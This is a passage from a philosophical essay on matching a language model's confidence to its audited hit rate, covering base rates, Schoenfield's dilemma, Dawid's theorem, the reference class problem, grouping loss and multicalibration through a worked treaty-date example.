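If π is 0.5, the result is 0.8. If π is 0.1, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. The report then makes 1871 about three times as likely as it was, but 1877 is still more likely. Anyone who adopted the source's 80% would commit the base-rate fallacy, which is judging by the reliability of a test or witness while ignoring how common or likely the thing reported was beforehand. Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that calibrationism as a whole is misguided because it relies on this fallacy.

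White also appeals to probability, but to argue that the position of people who treat themselves as thermometers may be less bad than it seems. Suppose a thermometer is right on 99 days in 100, and one July afternoon it reads ten below zero in Cairo. Nobody would be 99% confident that it was freezing. In explaining the reasoning behind White's rule, Sliwa and Horowitz note that once we have seen what a process produced, the relevant figure is how reliable we expected it to be given that outcome. A thermometer that is right on most days can still be wrong nearly every time it reports frost in Cairo in July.

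The same thing can happen in an audit. Imagine a model that correctly classifies 80% of true claims as true and 80% of false claims as false. An auditor tests it on two batches of 1,000 claims.

| | Half the claims are true | One claim in ten is true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it calls true | 400 | 80 |
| False claims it calls true | 100 | 180 |
| Share of its "true" verdicts that are right | 80% | 31% |
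| Hit rate over all its verdicts | 80% | 80% |

The model is equally good at telling true claims from false ones in both columns. But an auditor who looked only at its "true" verdicts would report a hit rate of 80% for the first batch and 31% for the second, because the hit rate for those verdicts depends on the batch's base rate. Someone who applied the first batch's 80% to a "true" verdict from the second would be badly overconfident. It would also be a mistake to lower the 31% because true claims were rare in the second batch, since the 31% already reflects that.

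The treaty audit's 80% is the share of right answers among those the model gave with 95% confidence, and it depends on how plausible those answers were to begin with. If most of them were unsurprising and 1871 is a surprising date for the treaty, 80% may be too much confidence to place in that date.

Whether 80% is too high depends on how the model goes wrong. Suppose a clear-looking scan always makes the model 95% confident, however improbable the date, and its readings justify multiplying the odds by only 4. If the odds in favour of 1871 start at 1 to 9, they should rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. Now suppose the model takes proper account of the history book and still arrives at 95%. That is odds of 19 to 1, so it must have treated the page as multiplying the odds by 171. If it always overstates the strength of its evidence by a factor of 4.75, the page really multiplies the odds by 36. The odds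 should then be 4 to 1, so 80% is right. Isaacs's charge is therefore fair against a rule that ignores priors. But if a model's confidence already reflects them, matching that confidence to a hit rate need not be a fallacy.

Roush's rule partly avoids this problem because the curve is supposed to be specific to the claim. In Roush's example, two friends who are normally equally good at sums split an ordinary restaurant bill, and one announces that they owe $500 each. That friend's general record with bills makes no difference, because the amount is so improbable that even a confident report of it is almost certainly a mistake. An audit that pools hundreds of different questions can't supply a curve this specific, so the model would have to make the adjustment itself.

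McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that a witness's credibility doesn't suffer when the reported outcome was unlikely only because it is so specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery. If so, the reasoning above doesn't threaten every exact date. Before reading the page, a model with no other information might give each year in a century a probability of 1%. That would make 1871 even less likely than it was to the reader of the history book, but only because a single year is so specific.

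Suppose, for example, that ten years are equally likely and a source is right 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong years. The probability that the year is 1871 and the source reports it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The probability that it is another year and the source mistakenly reports 1871 is 0.9 × 0.2/9, or 0.02. The report therefore raises the probability of 1871 from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. With the history book, the prior was also 10%, but a single rival year had the other 90%, and whenever the source was wrong about that rival, it reported 1871. The model has reason to doubt a date that was unlikely compared with the dates it might have confused it with.

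### Schoenfield's dilemma

Base rates affect the degree of confidence that a hit rate supports. Schoenfield (2015) argues in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that calibrationism faces a problem even if that degree is right, because its defenders have to say which claim should get it. They can assign it to the claim that the person judged to be true, which Schoenfield calls J-calibrationism, or to the claim that the person's evidence best supports, which is E-calibrationism. Guess Calibration is a form of J-calibrationism, and Evidential Calibration is a form of E-calibrationism.

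Schoenfield objects that J-calibrationism makes rationality too easy to achieve. Suppose someone follows the rule and is highly confident in a judgment. Their confidence matches their expected reliability, so their expected reliability must be high. The rule then makes it rational for them to be highly confident in that judgment. Following the rule is therefore enough to make anyone rational.

Schoenfield's objection is similar to Kelly's in the previous section, but Schoenfield's examples show that the problem is broader. Schoenfield has an excellent record at simple reasoning about coins in the morning after coffee. If Schoenfield saw a coin land heads 100 times one such morning and concluded that the next toss would be tails, J-calibrationism would count even this conclusion as rational because of that record.

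A J-calibrationist might restrict the rule to people who have positive reason for their estimate of their own reliability. Schoenfield replies that most of us have such reasons most of the time, since we constantly build up good records at ordinary tasks. If we insisted that these records were too weak as evidence, we would have to say the same of comparable bad records, and the rule could no longer require anyone to lower their confidence because of a bad record.

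The rule could also be one of several requirements, so that a person would have to match their confidence to their reliability and also judge the evidence correctly. Schoenfield objects that this leaves some people with no rational option. If the page reads 1877 and the model has concluded 1871, the model must be 80% confident in 1871 to follow the rule, but that confidence is irrational given what is on the page.

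E-calibrationism avoids these problems because it never counts a confident misreading as rational. But if a pilot judges that she has enough fuel when her evidence supports the opposite, and then learns that pilots at her altitude are right 60% of the time, E-calibrationism requires her to be 60% confident that she does *not* have enough. Schoenfield argues that this version of the view is unmotivated and has puzzling consequences.

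The lack of motivation is easy to see in an audit. The auditors counted how often the model's own answers were right, not how often the answers best supported by the evidence were right. A perfect reader of the same documents might have scored 99%. So if the treaty page gives 1877, the audit's 80% isn't an estimate of the probability that 1877 is correct.

So an audit can support only a J-type rule, and anyone who uses one must accept the first half of the dilemma. This may be acceptable if the rule is meant only to correct confidence. As in Christensen's reply to Kelly, a model that misread the page and lowered its confidence to 80% has responded correctly to the audit but incorrectly to the page. It can still escape Schoenfield's dilemma by rereading the page and changing its judgment. Until it does, 80% confidence in the wrong year is better than 95%.

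### Can a coherent forecaster learn from a bad record?

An older, more technical objection to the whole project comes from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), in which the statistician Dawid proved that a certain kind of coherent forecaster can't learn from evidence of being miscalibrated. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability.

Dawid's forecaster makes a new forecast every day, knowing how all the earlier ones turned out. Suppose that each evening the forecaster names a temperature they think tomorrow's high is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and that after many days the high has exceeded it 80% of the time. The forecaster's own probabilities still give no reason to start naming higher temperatures. The probability of exceeding each day's figure was 50% given everything known the evening before, including all the earlier misses. So according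 to those probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, and a long run of heads has no bearing on the next toss. The forecaster must, as Dawid puts it, "completely discount the possibility" of being miscalibrated, however bad the record gets.

Dawid's theorem generalises this to any infinite set of days, as long as the decision to include each day uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. The forecaster must be certain that the share of those days on which the event happens will approach the average forecast. No realistic forecaster is so sure of being calibrated, and Dawid took the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, not as a reason for forecasters to ignore their records.

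Dawid's theorem allows some kinds of recalibration. Dawid allows that someone who makes all their forecasts before seeing any results can coherently change a probability after seeing the record. The objection arises when they had the record before making the forecast. In an ordinary audit, the model answers all the questions without learning which answers were right. If it also arrived at 95% for the treaty before learning the audit results, the theorem doesn't prevent it from moving to 80%.

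Roush attributes the difficulty to using a single probability function for everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, the forecaster can avoid Dawid's result by representing their judgments about the record explicitly, with a separate function for reliability. Roush holds that a model can then coherently be 95% confident in the answer 1871 while believing that its 95% answers are right 80% of the time, provided it isn't absolutely certain of both how confident and how reliable it is. The model would violate the Principal Principle but not the laws of probability, and it could use Re-Cal to correct its confidence.

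This allows for self-doubt, but less than Roush suggests. Suppose the model is already 99% sure that it is 95% confident and that such answers are right 80% of the time. Suppose it also satisfies Cal, so that its confidence in 1871 given all this is 80%. Then by the laws of probability its overall confidence in 1871 can be at most 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 1, or 80.2%, so it can't coherently be 95%. If it is 95%, the model's conditional confidence isn't 80%, and conditionalizing won't take it there. The model can coherently start at 95%, think it unlikely that its answers are right only 80% of the time, learn from the audit that they are, and move to 80%. The audit can change its confidence because the model didn't already expect the result. On this reading, Roush and Dawid agree about the treaty.

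*Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location* (2024) defends calibrationism against the charge that it conflicts with Bayesian updating. It argues that Bayesian norms don't require people to keep their confidence when they have evidence that their reasoning was faulty.

### Discounting twice

Once the model has lowered its confidence in the answer 1871 from 95% to 80%, it could apply its calibration curve again. Suppose the audit also found that its answers at 80% confidence were right only 65% of the time. Should it then drop to 65%?

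It shouldn't, because the 65% comes from answers that the model initially gave at 80%, perhaps because the questions were harder or the scans worse. The model initially gave the treaty answer at 95% and then lowered it to 80%. To check that procedure, it needs the hit rate of answers with the same history. The best available figure is still the 80% from the original 400.

Roush makes the same point about people who can't stop second-guessing themselves. Each new round of doubt is about how reliable the previous round of correction was, though they suppose it is about the same question as before. Each round therefore needs its own evidence, from a smaller and more specific set of past cases, and that evidence usually runs out after a step or two. Roush's rule allows another revision only when there is new evidence about reliability, just as in ordinary updating we never use the same first-order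 evidence twice.

Applying the same discount twice would cancel its benefit. The 400 answers had a Brier score of 0.1825 at 95% confidence and would have scored 0.16 at 80%. If the model lowered its confidence in all of them again, to 65%, it would be 15 points underconfident instead of 15 points overconfident, and its score would return to 0.1825.

A language model could easily make this mistake. Its developers might use the audit to retrain it, so that it now gives 80% where it used to give 95%. If someone then shows it the old audit report, it may lower its confidence again. Or the model may correct its answers after reading the report, then pass them to a program that applies the same correction before a user sees them. In either case, the report describes uncorrected answers, so it doesn't justify the second correction. The retrained model may still give 95% for its belief about the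 treaty, because the page is unusually clear, but the audit didn't measure how often the retrained model is right when it gives 95%. To find out whether that figure is too high, somebody has to audit the retrained model.

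## Which group of past answers a belief belongs to

The rules for turning a hit rate into a degree of confidence don't specify which hit rate to use. The calculations so far have used the overall rate of 80%, but the treaty belief also belongs with the answers about dates (90% right) and the answers read from scans (70% right). Depending on which rate is used, the same rule puts the model's new confidence in the date 1871 anywhere from 70% to 90%.

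Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, traces this difficulty to the logician John Venn in 1866 and quotes the standard statement of it, by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. To find the probability of a single event, we first have to put it into a suitable class. But any event belongs to many classes, and different classes give different probabilities. Philosophers call the chosen class the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

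Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give an exact definition. Let e be a single case, and let F(e) be 1 if the case has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. We can measure how common the property is in large groups, but we can't measure the probability for e alone. The individual reference class problem arises for e if it belongs to two groups S₁ and S₂, neither of which lies inside the other, and

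Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ S₁] ≠ Pr[F(e) = 1 | e ∈ S₂].

In the treaty example, e is the model's answer, F(e) = 1 means the answer is right, and the two groups are dates and scans. Statistical methods can make a model's predictions match the rates of many groups at once, but Roth and Tolbert hold that these methods can't solve the problem for an individual case.

### Alfred at the rodeo

Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, adapts an older puzzle about people who get into a rodeo without paying. Of the 1,000 people there, only ten paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a former scout, and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian.

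We can easily discard the 99%, because we know more about Alfred than that he was in the crowd, but choosing between the other two figures is harder. Bolinger says that before we can match our confidence to the rate in a group, we need some justification for treating that group as the relevant one, and the figures alone don't provide it.

Bolinger's figures imply that at least one Canadian former scout paid, since nine paying former scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten people paid. In Roth and Tolbert's retelling, Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there, so he certainly paid and there is no puzzle. If there are others, the share of Canadian former scouts who failed to pay must be 0%, 33% or 50%, depending on how the groups overlap. It can't be 10%, so the figure for former scouts, which looks like the best evidence about Alfred, is wrong for Canadian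 former scouts like him.

Nobody can do the same calculation for the treaty, because none of the 400 answers was about a date the model had read from a scan.

| Answers given at about 95% confidence | Number | Hit rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 80% | 2 points |
| About dates | 60 | 90% | 4 points |
| Read from scanned documents | 40 | 70% | 7 points |
| Dates read from scanned documents | 0 | unknown | none |

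The standard error roughly measures how far a measured rate is likely to differ from the true one by chance. For a hit rate p based on n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so the model's true hit rate on scans could easily be as low as 56% or as high as 84%. Narrower groups resemble the treaty more closely but give a less precise estimate of how often the model is right. Auditors need four times as many answers to halve the standard error.

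The hit rate for dates read from scans could be quite different from both 90% and 70%, and two assumptions that are fully consistent with the audit give different rates. The first is that the model makes one kind of mistake with dates and an unrelated kind with scans, and has to avoid both to get a scanned date right. Its hit rate would then be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The second is that when a question is about a date, the odds of a right answer are multiplied by the same factor whether or not the model is reading a scan. The odds are 9 to 1 for dates, 2.33 to 1 for scans and 3.84 to 1 for answers in neither group, so the odds for scanned dates would be 9 × 2.33 / 3.84, or about 5.5 to 1, which is a hit rate of about 85%.

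### Rules for choosing the group

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. It explains why we ignore the crowd in Alfred's case, and why an insurer doesn't price a policy using the death rate of the human race. But we can't narrow the class to a single individual. Roth and Tolbert imagine an insurer who wants to know whether a customer called Alice will die within the year. If the insurer considers only past customers identical to Alice in every way, there won't be any.

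So where the insurer has to stop depends on what counts as reliable. If the standard error can be at most 3 points, the model must use all 400 answers, which gives 80%. If the limit is 5 points, it can use the dates, which gives 90%. If the limit is 8 points, it can also use the scans, but neither group is narrower than the other, so the rule doesn't settle which to use. It would be strange if relaxing the limit from 3 points to 5 raised the right confidence in 1871 from 80% to 90%.

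Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, tries to ease the conflict between narrowness and precision by arguing that precise figures for one class often justify a precise estimate for a more specific one, which we can then apply to the case. This helps when one group lies inside another. For example, the model could estimate the rate for scanned dates from the 80% for all its answers. But it could also start from the 90% for dates or the 70% for scans, and it would still need a reason to prefer one starting point.

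Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test. A reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no way of dividing it further would change the rate. If dates read from scans were homogeneous, no further fact about the treaty answer would matter, and the group's hit rate would be the right figure. But Roth and Tolbert point out that the test covers every possible division of the group, so nobody can confirm with finite data that a group passes it.

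Signs that a group fails are easier to find. The 400 answers look mixed, since the hit rate is 90% for dates and 78% for everything else, and a gap that large would be fairly unusual by luck alone. The evidence about scans is weaker, because the model was right on 70% of them and 81% of the rest, and chance could easily produce that difference. An auditor who sorted the answers in twenty different ways would also expect a striking gap or two even if the model were equally good at everything.

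Some ways of grouping past answers must be excluded. For example, a group could consist of the treaty answer and the 320 answers that the model got right. Its known members have a hit rate of 100%, and the treaty answer belongs to it by definition. If the treaty answer is grouped with the 80 wrong answers instead, the rate is zero. Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, and Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* treats them as a longstanding problem in their own right. A sensible precaution in an audit is to define groups by features that the auditors could record before marking the answers.

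### Knowing why the errors happen

In everyday life, we usually choose a group using what we know about causes. In Bolinger's example, a doctor assessing a growth looks at its size and shape and ignores that it was discovered on a Tuesday.

Roth and Tolbert give an example of someone choosing a group badly. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, belonged to a Washington club where most of the attendants but few of the members were black. A woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat, although all the attendants wore uniforms and he did not. She had relied on race when clothing was a much better guide to who worked there.

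The treaty audit could be read the same way. Suppose the auditors find that the model misread blurred digits in ten of the twelve scanned documents it got wrong. The scan group then looks highly relevant, and 70% may even be too high, since a misread digit makes a date wrong. Suppose instead that the errors came from pages with several columns, where the model joined the end of one line to the start of another. If the treaty is printed in a single column, those errors are weak evidence about it, and the 90% for dates looks like a better guide. The model may use the page layout without breaking Christensen's Independence requirement, because the number of columns isn't evidence for 1871 over any other year.

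This seems to me the most useful of the proposals, but it depends on having the causes right.

Roth and Tolbert note that any theory of how errors arise has to be checked against data, and that the data may not be enough to tell which of several rival theories is right. Twelve errors is a small sample to base a theory on.

### A problem for every account of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a group arises not only when probability is treated as a frequency, but also under the main alternatives. By his argument, a model can't avoid the choice just because its confidence is a degree of belief.

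On the logical account, as Bolinger summarises it, probability is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The treaty answer therefore has a probability of being right only relative to some evidence, and someone has to decide which evidence to use. The obvious choice is all of it, including the fact that the answer is a date read from a scan, but using it all requires a probability for the exact combination that nobody has tested.

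On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. The choice here is between set-ups, such as the model answering questions, the model answering questions about dates and the model reading scans, which may all have different tendencies to produce right answers.

That leaves degrees of belief, for which Hájek's argument, as Devanesan presents it, is a dilemma. If the only requirement is that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, people can believe almost anything. Someone could be 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they were 1% confident that it wouldn't. Such beliefs avoid the reference class problem, but they are useless as a guide to action. If we also require degrees of belief to fit the known frequencies, we have to decide which frequencies to use, which is the reference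 class problem again.

Devanesan criticizes a proposal to interpret a patient's medical risk as the doctor's degree of belief. If 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, and a doctor knows nothing else about a patient from that population, 3% is a reasonable degree of belief. But the patient may also have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete, and interpreting risk as a degree of belief doesn't help the doctor choose the number.

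Devanesan extends the argument to a patient taking two drugs. The doctor knows the effect of each drug alone, but together the effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. Without evidence about how the drugs interact, he concludes, the doctor can't rationally adopt any particular degree of belief about the result. The treaty example has the same structure, with a date and a scan in place of the drugs.

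### Which process did the audit test?

Even if an audit consisted entirely of scanned dates, its results might not apply to the treaty belief, because the model acting as judge may have been working differently when it formed that belief than it was during the audit.

Epistemologists know this as the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Smith's belief that there is a maple nearby comes from a process of forming beliefs by sight, which is fairly reliable. It also comes from a process of recognising maples by their characteristic look, which is more reliable, and from a process of identifying trees through a solid obstruction (here, the window), which is generally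 unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which of these processes must be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified.

Conee and Feldman think the prospects for an answer are "worse than bleak". They argue that everyday categories are too broad. The category "hasty glance", for example, covers both seeing that there is a tree in the garden, which a glance is enough for, and counting its leaves, which takes longer. Scientific categories don't single out one process either, since the same event in the brain is electrochemical, perceptual and visual. According to an overview on PhilArchive, Alvin Goldman first stated the problem in 1979, and there is no agreed solution.

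A language model may form a belief through a different process from the one the auditors tested. Suppose the auditors showed the model each scan as an image and asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. For the treaty scan, however, a separate text-recognition program extracted the text, and the model read it halfway through a long conversation. The model then described itself as "almost certain", which somebody converted to 95%. The prompt, the tools and the way of stating confidence all differ from those in the audit, and if the developers have updated the model since then, the model may differ too.

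It may also be unclear where the process starts. Weatherson argues in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that before we ask what type of process produced a belief, we must choose which particular process to consider. The process behind the treaty belief could begin when the text-recognition program receives the scan, or when the model receives the text. The choice matters if the program misread a 7 as a 1. The model would then have read its text correctly and still got the year wrong, and an audit that never used the program could not have detected this kind of error.

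But the model has a much easier task than a reliabilist, who has to identify the one type of process whose reliability determines whether a belief is justified. The model only has to judge whether the audited process was similar enough for its hit rate to be evidence. The time of day when the auditors asked their questions is unlikely to matter, but a new version of the model or a new text-recognition program might matter a great deal. Where a difference might matter, the model can give the old hit rate less weight, as in Roush's weighted average.

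One of Conee and Feldman's conditions on a solution is that the type must be chosen on principle, rather than case by case to produce the verdict we already wanted. The same condition applies here, and a model that picked the dates because 90% was the highest figure available would fail it. They also warn against types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", which already include the judgement that reliability was supposed to explain. The model might likewise put the treaty among the answers for which it had excellent evidence. That group probably has a high hit rate, but the model would have to rely on its own reading of the page to place the treaty in it.

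### When no group is privileged

One could argue that the audit gives the model no reason to change its mind, because the treaty answer belongs to many groups with different hit rates and nothing makes one group the right one. On this view, the model can't use any of the hit rates and may keep its 95% confidence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can have a reason to lower its confidence without knowing how far to lower it. Someone whose three bathroom scales show 80, 85 and 90 kilograms doesn't know their weight, but has good reason to doubt that it is 70. The hit rates for all answers together, for dates, for scans and for answers in neither group (79%) are all below 95%. So 95% would be the right confidence in a date read from a scan only if the combination removed the overconfidence that appeared in every part of the audit.

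Lawyers have had a similar argument about statistical evidence in court. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) concedes that reference class problems are everywhere, but argues that they don't rule out formal analysis using a class a witness has selected. Choosing the class takes judgement, and the choice may be open to challenge, but the same is true of much other evidence.

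The agreement between groups can prove only a limited amount, because the 400 answers include the dates and the scans, so the three figures are not independent. The evidence from dates alone is also fairly weak. A calibrated model would get about 57 of the 60 right, and would get 54 or fewer right about 8% of the time. Combinations can also have unexpected effects, as with Devanesan's two drugs, which each help a patient but may do harm together. However, doctors worry about this because they know of drugs that interact badly. Without a comparable reason to expect scanned dates to be an exception, the model should be less than 95% confident.

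The model also can't avoid the argument by finding one group with a high enough hit rate. Suppose it was right on all seven of the answers it gave with 95% confidence in the last ten minutes of the audit, and it reads the treaty in the last ten minutes of a working session. A model that is right 80% of the time will get seven out of seven about one time in five, and there is no reason to think that it is more accurate in the last ten minutes. The argument only requires agreement among plausible groups, which have enough answers to be informative and a credible connection to the model's errors.

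The objection is much stronger when plausible groups point to corrections in opposite directions. If the model had instead got 59 of the 60 dates right (98%), with the same results on scans and the same overall hit rate of 80%, its record on dates would suggest that 95% confidence is slightly too low, while its record on scans would suggest that it is far too high. Its expected hit rate on scanned dates would be about 69% if it has to avoid two separate kinds of error, but about 98% if the odds multiply as before. The audit doesn't show which assumption is right, so it doesn't show whether the model should become more or less confident.

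The model could give each assumption equal weight, which would make its expected reliability about 83%, well below 95%. The general reason is that a model starting at 95% has far more room to be overconfident than underconfident. But the equal weights didn't come from the audit, and a model that gave the second assumption 95% of the weight would end up at about 96%.

Reichenbach thought that in such cases we should gather more information about the overlap. If the true hit rate is around 80%, a hundred answers about dates read from scans, all given at 95% confidence, would bring the standard error down to 4 points.

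## How much a group average says about one answer

Suppose the auditors collect those hundred answers and the model gets 80 of them right. The treaty answer now has a group that fits it, and the model lowers its confidence from 95% to 80%, which makes it calibrated on scanned dates. But the 80% is an average, and the model may have been much more likely to get some of those dates right than others.

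Perhaps half the pages were sharp, and the model was certain to read them correctly, while the other half were smudged, and it had a 60% chance with each. It would then get about 80% right overall, just as it would with an 80% chance on every page. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A classifier assigns a 60% probability of cancer to each person in a group, and 60% of them do have cancer. But everyone in one half of the group might have it, and only 20% of the other half. The classifier would still be calibrated, but 60% would be the wrong probability for every person in the group.

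### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score has three parts, one of which measures differences of this kind. Let q be the true probability that an answer is right, given everything recorded about the case. For a model whose answers vary from run to run, we can think of q as how often it would be right if it answered the same question from the same page many times. If the model states a confidence of s, its expected penalty is

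q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

Now take a group of answers given at the same confidence, and let c be the group's hit rate. Averaging over the group gives

expected Brier score = (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The term (s − c)² is the calibration loss, the penalty for stating a confidence that differs from the hit rate. The average of (c − q)² is the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among answers given with the same confidence. The average of q(1 − q) is the irreducible loss, which even someone who knew every q could not avoid.

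For the scanned dates, with the model's confidence at 80%, the figures are as follows.

| | Sharp pages (q = 1.0) | Smudged pages (q = 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Irreducible loss | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Lowering the confidence from 95% to 80% removed a calibration loss of 0.0225 but left the rest of the loss unchanged. A model that gave 100% on sharp pages and 60% on smudged ones would also remove the grouping loss and score 0.12.

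How much loss counts as irreducible depends on what the description of a case includes. If the description included the model's answer and the year the states actually signed, every q would be 0 or 1, and the whole 0.16 would be grouping loss.

### Grouping loss in neural networks

Nobody knows q for real questions, so the grouping loss can't be calculated directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound. They divide answers given at similar confidence into regions and compare the regions' hit rates. Differences between these rates are part of the grouping loss, but the estimate is only a lower bound because it leaves out differences within each region.

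The researchers choose the regions with a decision tree, a program that looks for the divisions that best separate right answers from wrong ones. They build the tree on half of the data and measure the hit rates on the other half, because a tree can always find flukes in the data it was built on. They also subtract the spread that comes from chance alone and from grouping slightly different confidence levels together.

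If the answers in the original treaty audit are divided into dates, scans and everything else, the hit rates of 90%, 70% and 79% give a lower bound on the grouping loss of about 0.0025, or 0.0018 after the correction for chance. The corrected figure is about 1% of the Brier score of 0.16. The 400 answers could still have differed substantially in how likely they were to be right, because the bound includes only differences between the regions someone has tried. Nobody divided the scans into sharp and smudged ones, so it leaves out any difference in accuracy between those.

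Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but a substantial amount in most of the classifiers on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of the same objects. Recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated classifier was strongly overconfident on some of these pictures and underconfident on others, although its overall calibration curve looked fine. They also tested BART, an early language model, at sorting questions by topic, and detected grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on but none on the five it had.

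Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) published the first study of grouping loss in models that write their own answers, *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people, and measured its confidence by asking repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

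Yet they estimated that the grouping loss for birth dates was less than 2% of the Brier score. That estimate is only a lower bound, and grouping loss is itself an average, so some groups could still be very poorly calibrated.

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary recalibration with recalibrating separately within groups of questions. On questions about who composed a piece of music, ordinary recalibration cut Mistral's calibration loss by 95%, but the estimated grouping loss rose by a fifth. When they recalibrated within eight groups chosen by a decision tree, the estimated grouping loss fell to zero. Recalibrating by group showed no advantage on open-ended questions.

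### Matching many groups at once

Recalibrating each group separately is easy when no answer belongs to two groups. For overlapping groups, computer scientists use a stronger condition called multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its confidence matches the observed hit rate in every one of them, at every level of confidence. For each group g and each confidence v,

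Pr(right | confidence v, member of g) ≈ v.

One can calibrate a model within groups by repeatedly finding the group and confidence level where the mismatch between confidence and hit rate adds most to the Brier score, then replacing the confidence there with the observed hit rate. If the corrected answers make up a share μ of the total and their confidence was off by d, the correction lowers the score by μd². The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop.

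The procedure first moves all 400 original answers from 95% to 80%. The dates and the scans are now each off by 10 points, but the procedure corrects the dates first because there are 60 of them and only 40 scans. It moves the dates to 90%, and then moves the scans that are still at 80% to 70%. The treaty is both a date and a scan, so it moves to 90% with the other dates, and the correction for scans no longer applies to it. If the audit had contained more scans than dates, with the same hit rates, the treaty would have ended up at 70%. Both results are multicalibrated on the audited answers, since none of those was a scanned date. So multicalibration doesn't solve the individual reference class problem.

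A group average can still be very useful where there are data. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) group answers by topic and by how the model reasoned. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model labeled this reasoning for features such as expressions of uncertainty and revisions of earlier claims.

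In one illustration, they took computer-security answers given 70% to 80% confidence by a predictor already multicalibrated by topic. The average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These figures imply a grouping loss of about 0.04 before any correction for chance, the same as for the sharp and smudged pages. They presumably picked a striking case. Across four sets of questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

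A model can use such a record without violating Christensen's Independence requirement, because the model's wavering between 1871 and 1877 is only a fact about its reasoning.

### When two models disagree

The hundred new answers also test the two earlier estimates of the hit rate for scanned dates, 63% and 85%. The model got 80 right, which is strong evidence against the 63% estimate.

Roth and Tolbert turn this kind of test into a general argument. Suppose that two models, A and B, match the observed rates in every group that anyone has checked, but their probabilities differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. These disagreements fall into two sets, one where A gives the higher probability and one where B does. The larger set contains at least ε/2 of all cases. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the true rate is, at least one average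 must be more than ε/2 away from it. Somebody can therefore show that one of the models is wrong on this set. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score. The process, which first appeared in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), repeats until the models rarely disagree.

In Roth and Tolbert's example, both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. Making them agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with a 95% chance of success, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. The number of data points doesn't depend on how much information there is about each case.

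They conclude that the choice of reference class matters less when we make many predictions, because two equally well-supported models can't go on disagreeing about a large share of them. But it matters as much as ever for a single prediction. If A and B differ only about the treaty, the set of disagreements has one member, and the states either signed in 1871 or didn't, so there is no rate to compare the models with. Even after the procedure is complete, A and B may differ by any amount on the remaining 5% of cases, and the treaty could be one of them.

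Agreement also doesn't show that the models are right. Two models that both give 80% for every scanned date agree, but both ignore the difference between sharp and smudged pages. A third model that gives 100% for sharp pages and 60% for smudged ones will differ from them by 20 points on every page, and the share of correct dates on sharp pages will soon show which is right. Anyone who can identify a large enough group for which an average is wrong can therefore always challenge it.

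### No guarantee for each single answer

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether enough data would allow a guarantee about each answer separately, as auditors might hope. In its example, a doctor gives each patient a range, such as a fall in blood pressure of 10–15 mmHg, and 95% of these ranges are correct. Because that figure is an average over patients, if 5% of the patients are under 25, the doctor could be wrong about every one of them and right about everybody else.

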